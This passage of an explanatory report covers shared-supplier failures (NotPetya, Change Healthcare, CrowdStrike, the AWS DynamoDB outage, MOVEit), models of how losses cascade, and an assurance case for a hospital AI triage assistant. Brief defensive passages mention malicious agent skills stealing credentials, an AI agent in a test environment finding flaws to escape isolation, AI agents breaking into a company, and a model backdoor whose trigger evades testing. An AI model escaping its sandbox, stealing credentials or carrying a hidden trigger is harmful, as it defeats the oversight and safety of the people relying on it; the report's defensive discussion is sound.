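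Isolated execution means running an agent or skill where it can't reach other systems or stored credentials. This would have left ClawHavoc's credential stealer with little to take. Isolation is less reliable against an agent that can discover new flaws, as OpenAI's test environment showed. The isolated environment should therefore contain no valuable secrets, and someone should monitor it for escape attempts.

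Signing would let users confirm who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since. There is little evidence yet of how much this helps. The lockfile in Bhardwaj's tool can hold signatures, but the tool does not create them. Signatures would make it harder to tamper with a trusted author's skill, but the ClawHavoc attackers published their own skills and could have signed them.

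## Failure of a supplier that many organizations share

Narrow permissions and isolation limit the harm that a bad component can do inside the booking company, but they don't help when a supplier stops working. If the cloud service that runs the booking application fails, patients can't make appointments at any hospital that uses the application, however carefully the company vetted its code.

### NotPetya: malware through an accounting program

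M.E.Doc is an accounting program for dealing with Ukraine's tax authorities. Cisco Talos, a security research group that investigated the 2017 NotPetya attack, reports that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the program at the time, along with multinational companies operating there. Attackers stole an administrator's credentials at the program's maker and put a back door into releases dated April 14, May 15 and June 22. On June 27 they redirected the update server's traffic to their own machine for a little over three hours and sent out NotPetya, which encrypted files and disks. It looked like ransomware, but nobody could decrypt the data afterward.

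Talos saw no newly infected organizations outside those three hours. Once inside a company's network, however, NotPetya copied itself from computer to computer, partly through a flaw in unpatched versions of Windows. A multinational could therefore lose computers around the world because of one accounting program in Ukraine.

The Danish shipping company Maersk was one such victim. Its ships sailed normally, but it could not take new orders, as Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported the next day. The attack affected 17 of the 76 port terminals that Maersk's subsidiary ran, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. The chief executive said affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the one in Los Angeles stayed closed from June 27 to July 1, according to the Los Angeles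 Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Business was back to normal after two weeks. Maersk first estimated its loss at $200 million to $300 million and later raised the lower figure to $250 million.

The attack forced the American drug maker Merck to halt production temporarily. Partly because of the shutdown and partly because demand was high, Merck borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine that prevents certain cancers, from a US government stockpile. Merck estimates that the attack reduced its sales by $260 million in 2017 and by another $150 million in 2018, long after it had restored its computers.

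Port Economics, Management and Policy roughly estimates the total damage at $10 billion. The losses that Maersk and Merck reported make up only about 7% of that. Most other victims disclosed little, but economists have since tried to estimate how far the losses spread to their trading partners.

### Change Healthcare: a processor that stopped processing

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between US hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. The US health department has said that Change handled 15 billion transactions a year. Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024), in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, point out that a provider's failure can spread more widely when an industry relies on few providers.

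UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On February 12 the attackers used stolen credentials to enter a remote-access portal that did not require multi-factor authentication. Nine days later they released ransomware. UnitedHealth disconnected Change's systems to stop the malware from reaching anyone else and paid a ransom of $22 million.

The disconnection seems to have protected hospitals from infection, but it also cut off their income. Hospitals could still treat patients, but they could not send most of their claims by the usual route. In March the American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 94% reported financial harm. Almost three quarters also reported direct effects on patient care, for example because insurers could not approve treatments in time. The association was lobbying for relief, so hospitals in trouble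 may have been more likely to answer, but the number affected was clearly very large.

Pharmacy services largely recovered in about two weeks, but Change only began reconnecting its medical claims network in the second half of March. UnitedHealth helped hospitals and doctors get through the outage with loans and early payments, which totaled more than $6.5 billion by the time Witty testified. The attackers also stole data on about 190 million people, a harm that financial support could not reverse.

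### CrowdStrike: an update with no attacker

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can see and block malware that would hide from an ordinary program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, a new set of detection rules for Falcon crashed Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between one type of rule, which could test 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, and Falcon's code, which supplied only 20. During testing, and in the first rules of this type that CrowdStrike released, the 21st test accepted any value, so Falcon did not read the missing item. One of the July 19 rules required a specific value for that item, so Falcon tried to read past the end of its list and Windows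 crashed.

CrowdStrike's software for checking new rules before release was also built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 items, so the bad rule passed. The company relied on that check, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier rules. Loading the new file on a test machine would probably have revealed the problem. CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new rule this way.

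The bad file went to everyone at once because CrowdStrike treated rules differently from code. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of Falcon's code went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to other customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. That choice did not delay rules, which CrowdStrike treated as "configuration data" and released quickly because they described new attack methods. It released 10 to 12 such updates a day. Adam Meyers, a company executive, told Congress that all customers received them "in one session", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024).

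Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows devices. But CrowdStrike's customers included more than half of the 500 largest US companies, and many of them ran essential services. The US Government Accountability Office lists grounded flights and interrupted hospital care among the effects. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights in five days. The airline estimated in a filing that it lost $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in other costs, but saved $50 million on fuel, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*.

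CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but a machine that had already crashed often could not stay on long enough to download the replacement. Falcon's kernel component loads early in startup to get ahead of malware, so on July 19 many machines crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected machines, preferably on a wired connection, which connects faster than wireless. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a limited mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. A Microsoft tool automated the steps, but a technician still had to start each machine from separate media such as a USB stick.

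More than 97% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by July 24 and about 99% by July 29. These figures measure whether Falcon was running, not whether customers had resumed normal work.

### Amazon Web Services: one empty address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing by region. Its Northern Virginia region failed on the night of October 19, 2025. The problem began with DynamoDB, a database that customers and other AWS services use. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and the region's DNS entry for DynamoDB had become empty.

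AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes the automation behind that entry. One program regularly produced a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, in separate data-center zones, applied the plans. That night one copy was unusually slow. Before starting, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's entry, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use, which removed every address from the entry. The deletion also left the system unable to apply any further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

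They restored the entry in less than three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14. The main steps, in Pacific time, were:

- 11:48 p.m.: Programs can no longer find DynamoDB. The system that manages AWS's physical servers also depends on it and gradually loses its registration of those servers.
- 2:25 a.m.: Engineers restore the entry. The management system tries to register all of the servers again, but there are so many that requests expire before it can finish them. Customers can't start new virtual servers.
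- 4:14 a.m.: Without an established procedure for this problem, engineers limit incoming requests and restart parts of the management system.
- 5:28 a.m.: New virtual servers start again, but many get no network connection at first because of a backlog of network settings.
- 6:52 a.m.: Engineers discover that automatic health checks are failing because of these delays and removing healthy equipment from service.
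- 9:36 a.m.: They switch off the automatic removal.
- 2:20 p.m.: Most services are back to normal.

Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, so applications that needed nothing else from AWS could continue, but many applications also needed other AWS services. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counts 142 affected services at AWS and its parent, Amazon. Users also lost access to ChatGPT, Snapchat, Disney+ and the payment app Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

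AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes how a different DynamoDB fault in the same part of the US also disrupted dependent services in September 2015. AWS publishes such summaries only for its broadest failures, and as of July 2026 the latest one listed was for the October 2025 event.

### MOVEit: theft without a lasting outage

A shared supplier can also cause widespread harm while its service keeps running. In May 2023 a criminal group exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and copied files that organizations had stored in it. The security company Emsisoft counted about 2,700 affected organizations. Many had never used MOVEit themselves. British Airways and the BBC, for example, had staff data stolen because their payroll provider, Zellis, used it.

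Most victims could keep working, so spare systems and paper procedures would have made no difference. They would have lost less if they had deleted files after each transfer, or if their contractors had held less data.

### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged release, a supplier sends an update to a small group of machines and checks for problems before sending it to larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its detection rules after the outage. If it had sent the July 19 file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, the update would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, even if the company had still taken 78 minutes to respond. If the first group had been CrowdStrike's own computers, customers might have noticed nothing.

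The release should stop automatically when something goes wrong, because staff may not notice a problem at night. A crashed computer can't report an error, so the system also has to stop the release when computers unexpectedly stop reporting. The release needs enough time between stages for slower faults to appear. The July 19 fault would not have required a long wait, since it crashed machines almost at once.

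Releasing updates in stages delays protection for the later groups. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) stressed that attackers are moving faster, which is a fair reason to keep that delay to hours instead of weeks. CrowdStrike now lets customers decide where and when new rules arrive. A hospital could use this to update office computers first and emergency department computers later, if it has staff who can watch the first group.

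A staged rollout by the supplier would not have stopped NotPetya, because the attackers controlled the update server and could have ignored any schedule. Customers might have helped themselves by delaying installation. The last release with a back door came out five days before the attack, so a three-day delay would have been too short, but a seven-day delay could have kept that release out. This would have helped only if the previous version was clean, and Talos lists two earlier releases that also had a back door.

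A limit on what its automation could do would have helped AWS. It ran three copies of the program that applied the plans to protect against the loss of a data center, but all three could change the same entry. A rule against leaving that entry empty would have kept DynamoDB reachable. AWS switched off this automation worldwide and promised to add further protections before restarting it. It is also limiting how much equipment the health checks can remove at one time, because these automatic removals had prolonged the outage.

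### Undoing the damage

A rollback restores the previous version of a file or setting. CrowdStrike's rollback protected machines that came online after it, but most machines that had already crashed needed further repair. At AWS, restoring the DNS entry brought back DynamoDB but not the systems that had failed while the entry was missing. NotPetya left nothing to roll back, so Maersk had to reinstall its systems. Its chairman later said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, according to the logistics research firm Ti Insight.

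Recovery depends on access that still works when the main system doesn't. After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to reach each machine, and they also needed the keys to any encrypted disks. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that encryption complicated the repair for some organizations. An organization that stored its keys only on a crashed server would first have had to repair that server. A printed or separately stored copy of the most important keys would have helped, although such a copy could also be stolen.

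Backups need the same separation. Witty told senators that the attack on Change had locked its backup systems as well. If an attacker who controls the main network can also reach the backups, the company may lose both copies of its data.

Even AWS engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue with other repairs. For almost three hours, customers also couldn't open or view support cases. The support site had correctly moved to another region, but it locked out legitimate users because a system that supplied account information was returning incorrect data. AWS had only planned for that system failing to respond.

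These weaknesses are hard to find without rehearsing a recovery. AWS is adding tests of how its server-management system recovers, after finding that it had no established procedure for the state the system was in. Maersk could not have learned how to restore 45,000 computers by restoring one office computer from a backup. The booking company should test whether it can rebuild its whole service while its usual log-in system is unavailable.

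Moving software out of the kernel would reduce the need for recovery. If Falcon had run as an ordinary program, the bad rule would probably have crashed only Falcon. In the congressional hearing, Meyers defended kernel access as the most effective way to see attacks and prevent tampering. CrowdStrike says that Windows does not yet offer a full alternative, but the company moves functions out of the kernel as Windows allows. It also added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list, so the same mistake should no longer crash the computer.

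### Working without the system

Offline procedures let people continue an essential task only if the information they need can still reach them. During the CrowdStrike outage, emergency call centers in Phoenix and Portland, Oregon, lost their computerized dispatch systems but answered calls and handled the information manually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). They could do this because their telephones still worked. In Middletown, Ohio, emergency calls did not arrive at all, so the police had to announce other numbers.

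Maersk's staff used WhatsApp, Twitter and sticky notes to move cargo. The chairman said that volume fell by only 20% and that employees handled the remaining 80% by hand. He did not say what period the figure covered, and it can't apply to the terminals that closed. Still, it suggests that improvisation saved a large part of the business. Improvising also cost money, and a company with fewer experienced employees might not have managed it.

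No workforce could replace a service like Change's by handling 41 million transactions a day on paper and by telephone, though a pharmacy could handle its most urgent prescriptions that way. A hospital that relies on the booking application could more easily manage without it for a day if staff printed the next day's appointments and patients' telephone numbers every evening. They would have to reconcile their notes with the database later, and protect the printed lists because they contain private information.

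### A second supplier

A second supplier can take over when the first fails, but only if switching is practical. In the hospital association's survey, about two thirds of respondents found it difficult to switch to another claims processor during the Change outage. They needed new connections and agreements at the same time as many other hospitals. A hospital already connected to a second processor would have been much better prepared, if that processor had reserved capacity for it.

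If an organization had used another company's security program on half of its machines, those machines would have kept working during the CrowdStrike outage. This would have helped a call center only if each half could do all the essential jobs. If all reception desks used one product and all dispatch desks used the other, a failure of either product would stop the work.

Using another region of the same cloud company is a more limited backup. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use them, though changes took longer to reach Northern Virginia. But the outage also affected some customers in every other region. Redshift, an AWS service for analyzing data, looked up certain user groups through Northern Virginia wherever the customer's data was. For about an hour and a half, customers whose logins relied on that lookup could not run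 queries. Customers who logged in with accounts stored in Redshift itself were unaffected.

Two suppliers can also depend on the same third company. ChatGPT and Perplexity both failed in the AWS outage, as did the investment apps Coinbase and Robinhood and the games Fortnite and Roblox. A company that kept Perplexity as a backup for ChatGPT would have lost both at once.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that each supplier fails on a given day for reasons of its own, and s the chance that a supplier they share fails and takes both down. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing both suppliers is

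s + (1 − s) × p²

If two suppliers each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If both also rely on a cloud region with a 0.1% chance of failing, and its failure would disable them both, the chance rises to about 0.11%, or 11 times as much. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how even a fairly reliable shared dependency can account for most of the remaining risk. Adding a third supplier that relies on the same region would hardly help.

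A buyer can ask both suppliers which cloud regions, log-in services and network companies they rely on, and compare the answers. The suppliers may not know all of their own indirect dependencies, as AWS's problems with Redshift suggest. They also change their arrangements, so the buyer has to ask again. A joint exercise that simulates the loss of a region could reveal dependencies that a questionnaire misses. Such hidden concentration is one reason some regulators now oversee large cloud companies directly.

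An organization that splits work among suppliers also has to pay for a second contract, and its staff have to learn two systems and keep data consistent between them. An application that must run on either cloud can use only the features that both offer, or needs separate code for each. The mechanism that switches between suppliers is a new dependency and can fail, as AWS's health checks did when they removed healthy equipment.

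Sharing complete patient records with a second supplier makes the service more likely to stay available, but it also gives thieves a second target. If each supplier has a 1% chance of a data breach in a year and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 1% to 1.99%. A second way to reach the patient database may be worth this risk because doctors need the records within minutes, whereas the hospital could reasonably accept a day without text-message reminders.

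## Estimating how far a cascade would reach

A hospital can ask two suppliers which cloud region each relies on. A government or an insurer has the harder problem of estimating how much of the economy would stop if a supplier shared by thousands of organizations went down. Researchers have tried to estimate this using tables of how industries depend on each other, models of how failures spread through networks, and records of real payments and attacks.

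### Losses passed from one sector to the next

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a table of what each industry needs from the others. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, turned this into a model of breakdowns. It measures inoperability, which Santos (2006), in *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems*, defines as the share of a system's intended production that a disruption affects. The equation is

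q = A*q + c*

Here q lists the inoperability of every sector, from 0 (normal) to 1 (nothing works), and c* lists the direct shocks. A* is a table of how much each sector depends on the others. An entry of 0.6 for payments on cloud means that any rise in the cloud's inoperability raises that of payments by 0.6 times as much.

As an invented example, suppose an attack disables half of all cloud services and hits nothing else directly. Payments' dependence on cloud services is 0.6. Hospitals' dependence is 0.3 on cloud services and 0.2 on payments.

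- Cloud: 0.50
- Payments: 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30
- Hospitals: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.21

More than a quarter of the hospitals' loss comes through payments. If payment companies set up backups that cut their dependence on cloud to 0.2, their loss would fall to 0.10 and the hospitals' loss would fall to 0.17, even if the hospitals changed nothing.

The model is linear, so a shock twice as large does twice the damage. Real organizations rarely behave like this. A hospital may hardly notice losing a tenth of its computer services but have to turn patients away when it loses most of them. The table of dependence also stays fixed, so the model doesn't account for organizations switching to another supplier or to paper. Researchers usually fill in the table from statistics on what industries buy from one another, but spending is a poor guide to dependence on software. Log4j, for example, was free,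 so purchase records would not have shown that it mattered.

The basic equation also doesn't show how quickly losses arrive or how long they last. It gives only the losses once they have spread through the economy. Dynamic versions add a recovery speed for each sector. If hospitals produce $1 billion of care a day, start at an inoperability of 0.21 and recover steadily over ten days, they lose about $1 billion. If recovery takes 60 days, they lose about $6 billion.

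Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, reports what a dynamic version gave for six scenarios taken from earlier studies.

| Scenario | Estimated US loss |
|---|---|
| Attack on hospitals and the health sector | $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion |
| Coordinated attack on several critical sectors | $24.2 billion to $47.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6 billion to $34.8 billion |
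| Loss of city government systems | $23.3 billion |
| Attack on major internet carriers | $1.5 billion |
| Long outage at a major cloud provider | $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion |

The tenfold range for hospitals comes from different assumptions about how much stops at first and how quickly it recovers. Even the highest figure is about 0.3% of a year's US economic output. The cloud estimate is low because the model assumes a fairly quick recovery, and it may be too low. By its own estimate, Delta Air Lines alone had a net loss of about $500 million from the CrowdStrike outage, close to the lower figure for a nationwide cloud failure. The events differ, and some of Delta's passengers will have paid other airlines, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt the lower figure.

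Sector averages also don't show which company has failed. An inoperability of 0.5 could mean that every cloud provider is working at half capacity, or that the largest one is down and the others are fine. The two cases would affect a given hospital very differently. Welburn and Strong therefore extended the method to incidents at individual firms. Their extension requires data on who supplies whom, which are much harder to get than industry statistics.

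### Models with a tipping point

A small shock does little damage in a linear model, but the sociologist Duncan Watts (2002) studied networks in which one occasionally brings down almost everything. Each member fails once a certain share of its neighbors has failed. If that share is 20%, a company with five partners or fewer fails as soon as one of them does, but a company with ten fails only when two do.

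A single failure can spread across the whole network only if enough of the easily toppled members are connected to one another. If links are scarce, the failure can't spread far, and if every member has very many links, one failed neighbor makes little difference. Between these extremes, most shocks die out, but occasionally one that looks no worse than the rest spreads through the entire network. Past shocks that did little harm are therefore poor evidence that the next will be harmless.

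Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) modeled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations controlled over a communications network that needs electricity. When a member of one network fails, its partner in the other fails too, which cuts off more members of the first, and so on. In the simplest case, where each member has four random links on average, a single network keeps a large connected core until about 75% of its members have failed. Two interdependent networks lose their connected cores suddenly, when about 39% of one network's members have failed.

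There is some evidence of such tipping points inside computer systems. After AWS restored its database in October 2025, so many servers tried to register again at once that its server-management system could not recover on its own. A worm also has a tipping point, since it grows only if each compromised publisher leads, on average, to the compromise of more than one other.

There is much less evidence for tipping points between organizations. Buldyrev's simplest model leaves out backups, manual work and repairs while a failure spreads, and real companies have all of these. Nobody has measured how many suppliers a typical company can lose before it stops operating. These models can't yet be used to forecast how many companies a given incident would stop, but they are a good reason to look for hidden circular dependencies, such as a cloud provider whose repair tools run on its own cloud.

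### A simulated attack on a large bank

Payments between banks form one of the few networks for which researchers have nearly complete data. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) used data on every payment made in 2018 through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers. Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, and five banks sent around half of it.

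For each day, the researchers supposed that one of those five banks could receive payments but not send any. They recalculated how much money every other bank would have had in its Federal Reserve account that evening. They counted a bank as impaired if that balance was more than two standard deviations below the bank's average for the previous 30 days. An impaired bank is unusually short of cash, which is much less serious than being bankrupt.

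On average only 6% of banks became impaired, but they held 38% of all bank assets, excluding those of the bank under attack, because some of them were very large. In the version published in 2022, this share of assets is 31%. An attacker who could pick the worst possible day would do about 63% more damage than on an average day. In another test, the researchers used regulators' confidential client lists to simulate the failure of a technology company that serves several large and medium-sized banks. The failure impaired banks holding 60% of assets on average.

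One of the simulations works much like Watts's model. Each bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its payments exceed its receipts by more than at any other time in 2018. This added only about 1% to the impairment. But the banks that stopped held back payments worth, on average, three quarters of a day's US economic output, so many of their customers would have waited for money. The mild result also depends on the high threshold and on the period, since banks in 2018 held far larger reserves relative to their payments than before the 2008 financial crisis. Frightened banks with smaller reserves might stop much sooner.

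### A real attack on a banks' supplier

Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, could check such simulations against an actual event. An attack forced a technology company offline for several days, so some banks could no longer send Fedwire payments in their usual way. They compared the company's customers with banks that did not depend on it, and kept the company's name and the dates of the attack secret.

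The comparison suggests that the attack reduced the amount of money the customers sent on the first day by 46%. They still sent the rest by switching to slower, more manual methods. The attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day, and would have disrupted 0.7% if the customers had not switched.

Other banks then received less than they expected. Smaller ones tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve and larger ones from other banks, while the very largest used their own reserves. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, which gave everyone time to catch up. As a result, the shortage did not spread much beyond the banks that the company's customers normally paid.

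This doesn't refute the simulated figure of 60%, because the two percentages measure different things. The real company's customers also accounted for only a small part of all Fedwire payments, whereas the simulated provider served some of the biggest banks. But the simulation assumed that the provider's clients could send no payments for a whole day, and the real clients managed to send about half of theirs. In the article's 2025 version, Kotidis and Schreft conclude that continuity plans cut the effect by more than half. A model that left out such plans would have badly overestimated the effect of this attack.

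### NotPetya's effect on its victims' customers

Companies outside banking have no equivalent of the Federal Reserve to lend to them overnight. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) studied how NotPetya affected the trading partners of eight large listed companies it hit, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. They used a commercial database of supply relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight, then compared the change in each one's profits with the change at companies of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such link.

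The customers' yearly operating profits fell by 1.3% of their assets relative to the comparison group, or about a quarter of the typical company's profit. The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Profits fell by 2.9% of assets for customers with one to four suppliers in the victim's industry, with no measurable drop for those with five or more. There was no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

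Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported. The 2023 journal version keeps this fourfold ratio, but the ratio is much less certain than the finding that customers lost money. By the averages printed in the paper, $7.3 billion is 1.3% of the customers' yearly profits. The measured fall, however, was 1.3% of their assets, which would come to about $118 billion a year, far too high to be believable. A few very large companies own most of the assets, and an average across all the customers may not apply to them. The researchers call their total conservative, but it is better treated as a rough guess.

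Affected customers coped by spending cash and drawing on credit they had already arranged with banks, and did not cut jobs or investment. They were more likely to find new suppliers in the victim's industry within six months, and later to drop the victim as a supplier. However, most were large companies in a growing economy. A small company with no credit line might have closed, and the study wouldn't have recorded it.

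### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of organizations that use the same supplier. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) found that AWS, Microsoft Azure, Microsoft's hosted email, the network company Cloudflare and the certificate company DigiCert were each connected to at least 95 of the 100 largest US banks. This shows who could be affected but not how badly, because a bank that runs its payments on AWS counts the same as one that only stores old brochures there.

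Economists more often square each supplier's market share and add the results, a measure called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. A single supplier with the whole market scores 1, and ten equal suppliers score 0.1. If ten log-in services share a market equally but all run in the same cloud region, the index is still 0.1, although a failure of that region would take down all ten. A component's reach has the opposite weakness, because it includes indirect dependents but not their importance.

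Both problems come from missing data about suppliers' own suppliers, which also weakens every model described above. In the invented example, suppose that hospitals also depend 0.4 on a log-in service, which depends 0.9 on the cloud although everyone believes it to be independent. The log-in service then loses 0.45 and the hospitals' loss rises from 0.21 to 0.39, so an analyst who didn't know about that connection would miss nearly half of the damage.

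Researchers often lack reliable data on how organizations depend on one another. Crosignani and colleagues had to leave out two known NotPetya victims, DLA Piper and Saint-Gobain, because their database lacked records of the companies' trading partners. Chang and colleagues relied on a commercial model that automatically matches companies to suppliers, sometimes incorrectly. Money and Banking, an economics blog, notes that studies of financial networks often need records of individual institutions or transactions that are not public. Even regulators' lists of a provider's clients don't show what that provider depends on.

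### Insurers' scenarios and regulators' stress tests

Insurers need to estimate a cascade's reach because one failure could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Chang and colleagues ran a model from CyberCube, a company that analyzes cyber risk for insurers, on the 100 largest US banks. In one scenario, destructive malware hits a cloud provider. The banks' combined loss had a median of $0.2 billion, but it exceeded $5.5 billion in one run in ten and $43.5 billion in one run in a thousand. The malware affected between one and 90 banks, depending on the run.

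The study also reports that catastrophes could cost banks 66 times as much as routine incidents. This ratio is based on the sum of one-in-a-thousand losses from six scenarios, which are very unlikely to all happen in the same year. But the model leaves out any spread of losses between banks. It also lacks data on how well each bank would recover.

Other scenarios have produced far larger estimates. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) cites two from the insurance market Lloyd's of London. One, from 2015, put the cost of a cyberattack that blacks out the northeastern United States at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. The other, from 2023, put the worldwide cost of an attack on the financial system at $3.5 trillion over five years.

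No attack has caused losses close to those in the trillion-dollar scenarios. Johansmeyer found 24 attacks since 1998 that struck many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. In an earlier article, Johansmeyer put the losses from such catastrophes at about $300 billion over 25 years, less than a tenth of the loss in the 2023 Lloyd's scenario. The scenarios estimate what rare events would cost, so the lack of such an event so far doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. But without one, nobody has been able to check the assumptions behind them.

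The kind of event that scenario writers feared has occurred on a smaller scale. In 2014, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* warned that major software providers such as Oracle link the world's largest companies to one another. In 2024, CrowdStrike's faulty update spread through such a link, but most of the crashed computers were working again within days.

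The record of past losses is also unreliable. Johansmeyer's 93 estimates come from 20 sources, several of them popular lists of famous viruses, and Johansmeyer found only one estimate for ten of the 24 events. Estimates for the MOVEit thefts conflicted so much that Johansmeyer turned to an insurance expert. Johansmeyer also works as a reinsurance broker, as *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) discloses, and argues that exaggerated fears keep investors away from cyber insurance.

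Regulators' stress tests usually have a different purpose. The European Central Bank's 2024 test examined how 109 banks would respond and recover if an attack had damaged the databases of their main systems. Of these banks, 28 also carried out an actual recovery test. The exercise produced no total loss to compare with a real one, and it didn't measure a cascade because each bank considered damage to its own systems. It can still improve the loss estimates, because a tested recovery time could replace the assumption that made Eling's hospital figures vary tenfold. The central bank told banks to improve how they assess their dependence on technology suppliers and estimate their own losses.

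### Whether the danger is underrated

Johansmeyer is the most persistent advocate of the view that cyber losses stay within bounds. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer counts four catastrophes in 16 months, totaling only $5.7 billion of damage. Johansmeyer's main explanation is that cyber damage is reversible. After a hurricane, crews must clear debris and reach tens of thousands of separate places, whereas one software fix can often repair many computers remotely. Eling also considers the modeled losses small enough to insure, since hurricanes and tsunamis have cost more.

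The real cases partly support this. Banks switched to manual payments, NotPetya's indirect victims borrowed money, and those with enough other suppliers had no measurable losses. But some damage was hard or impossible to reverse. Technicians had to repair many machines by hand after the CrowdStrike outage, and nobody could decrypt the data NotPetya had encrypted.

A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about rare ones. If a catastrophe has a one in 200 chance of happening in any year, there is an 88% chance of not seeing it in 25 years. Most of that record also dates from before AI agents could break into a company on their own, as they did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

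The better argument that the danger is underrated is that victims may not always be able to get the outside help they need to recover. They could in each of the cases that researchers have measured, because other suppliers still worked, banks were willing to lend, and the Federal Reserve could extend its hours. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, criticize earlier work for treating cyberattacks and financial conditions as independent, and find that an attack does more harm when markets are already under strain. An attacker can wait for such a moment. NotPetya, which left its indirect victims with a year of poor profits in 2017, could have bankrupted some of them in the autumn of 2008, when banks were cutting off credit.

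## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

A hospital needs evidence about its own suppliers to judge whether its emergency department would keep working during a cloud failure. It can't judge this from even a good estimate of what the failure would cost the economy. The hospital can combine the evidence about its suppliers in an assurance case that other people can check.

### The parts of a case

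Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage assistant that reads a nurse's notes and suggests how soon each patient needs a doctor. The assistant consists of open-source packages, the hospital's own code and a hosted model. The hospital wants to show that no single supplier's compromise or outage stops safe triage for more than an hour.

That statement is the top claim. The context sets its limits: this department, its usual staff and number of patients, the current software versions, and a definition of safe triage. Evidence is something a reviewer can check, such as the record of a drill. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim.

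A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a drill in which staff needed 90 minutes to switch to paper. An undercutting defeater only gives a reason to doubt the claim, such as the fact that a successful drill took place on a quiet morning.

Engineers usually draw a case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles contain the claims, called goals. Parallelograms show how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, circles contain the evidence, and rounded boxes at the side give the context. Claims–Arguments–Evidence diagrams have one main symbol for each of those three elements, and the context usually goes into the wording of the claims. These diagrams put an argument between a claim and its support, a step that GSN diagrams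 can omit. For a small case, a table works as well as either notation.

### The triage case

The hospital argues that it knows which suppliers triage depends on, has made a harmful change unlikely, and can work without any one of those suppliers.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory: the hospital knows every supplier that triage depends on | An SBOM made from the lockfile, plus a list of hosted services | The model's provider may rely on a cloud company that isn't on the list |
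| Origin: every package came from its project's usual pipeline | Provenance attestations, checked at each installation | An attacker who controls that pipeline can produce valid attestations |
| Vetting: harmful updates don't reach the assistant | Logs of a seven-day cooldown and a malware scan for every update | Malware may stay hidden for longer, as the XZ back door did |
| Model behavior: the model doesn't rate urgent patients as non-urgent | A test on 500 past urgent cases without such an error | A backdoor may have a trigger that the test didn't include |
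| Fallback: staff can switch to paper triage within an hour | A drill in which the switch took 25 minutes | The drill took place by day, and fewer staff work at night |

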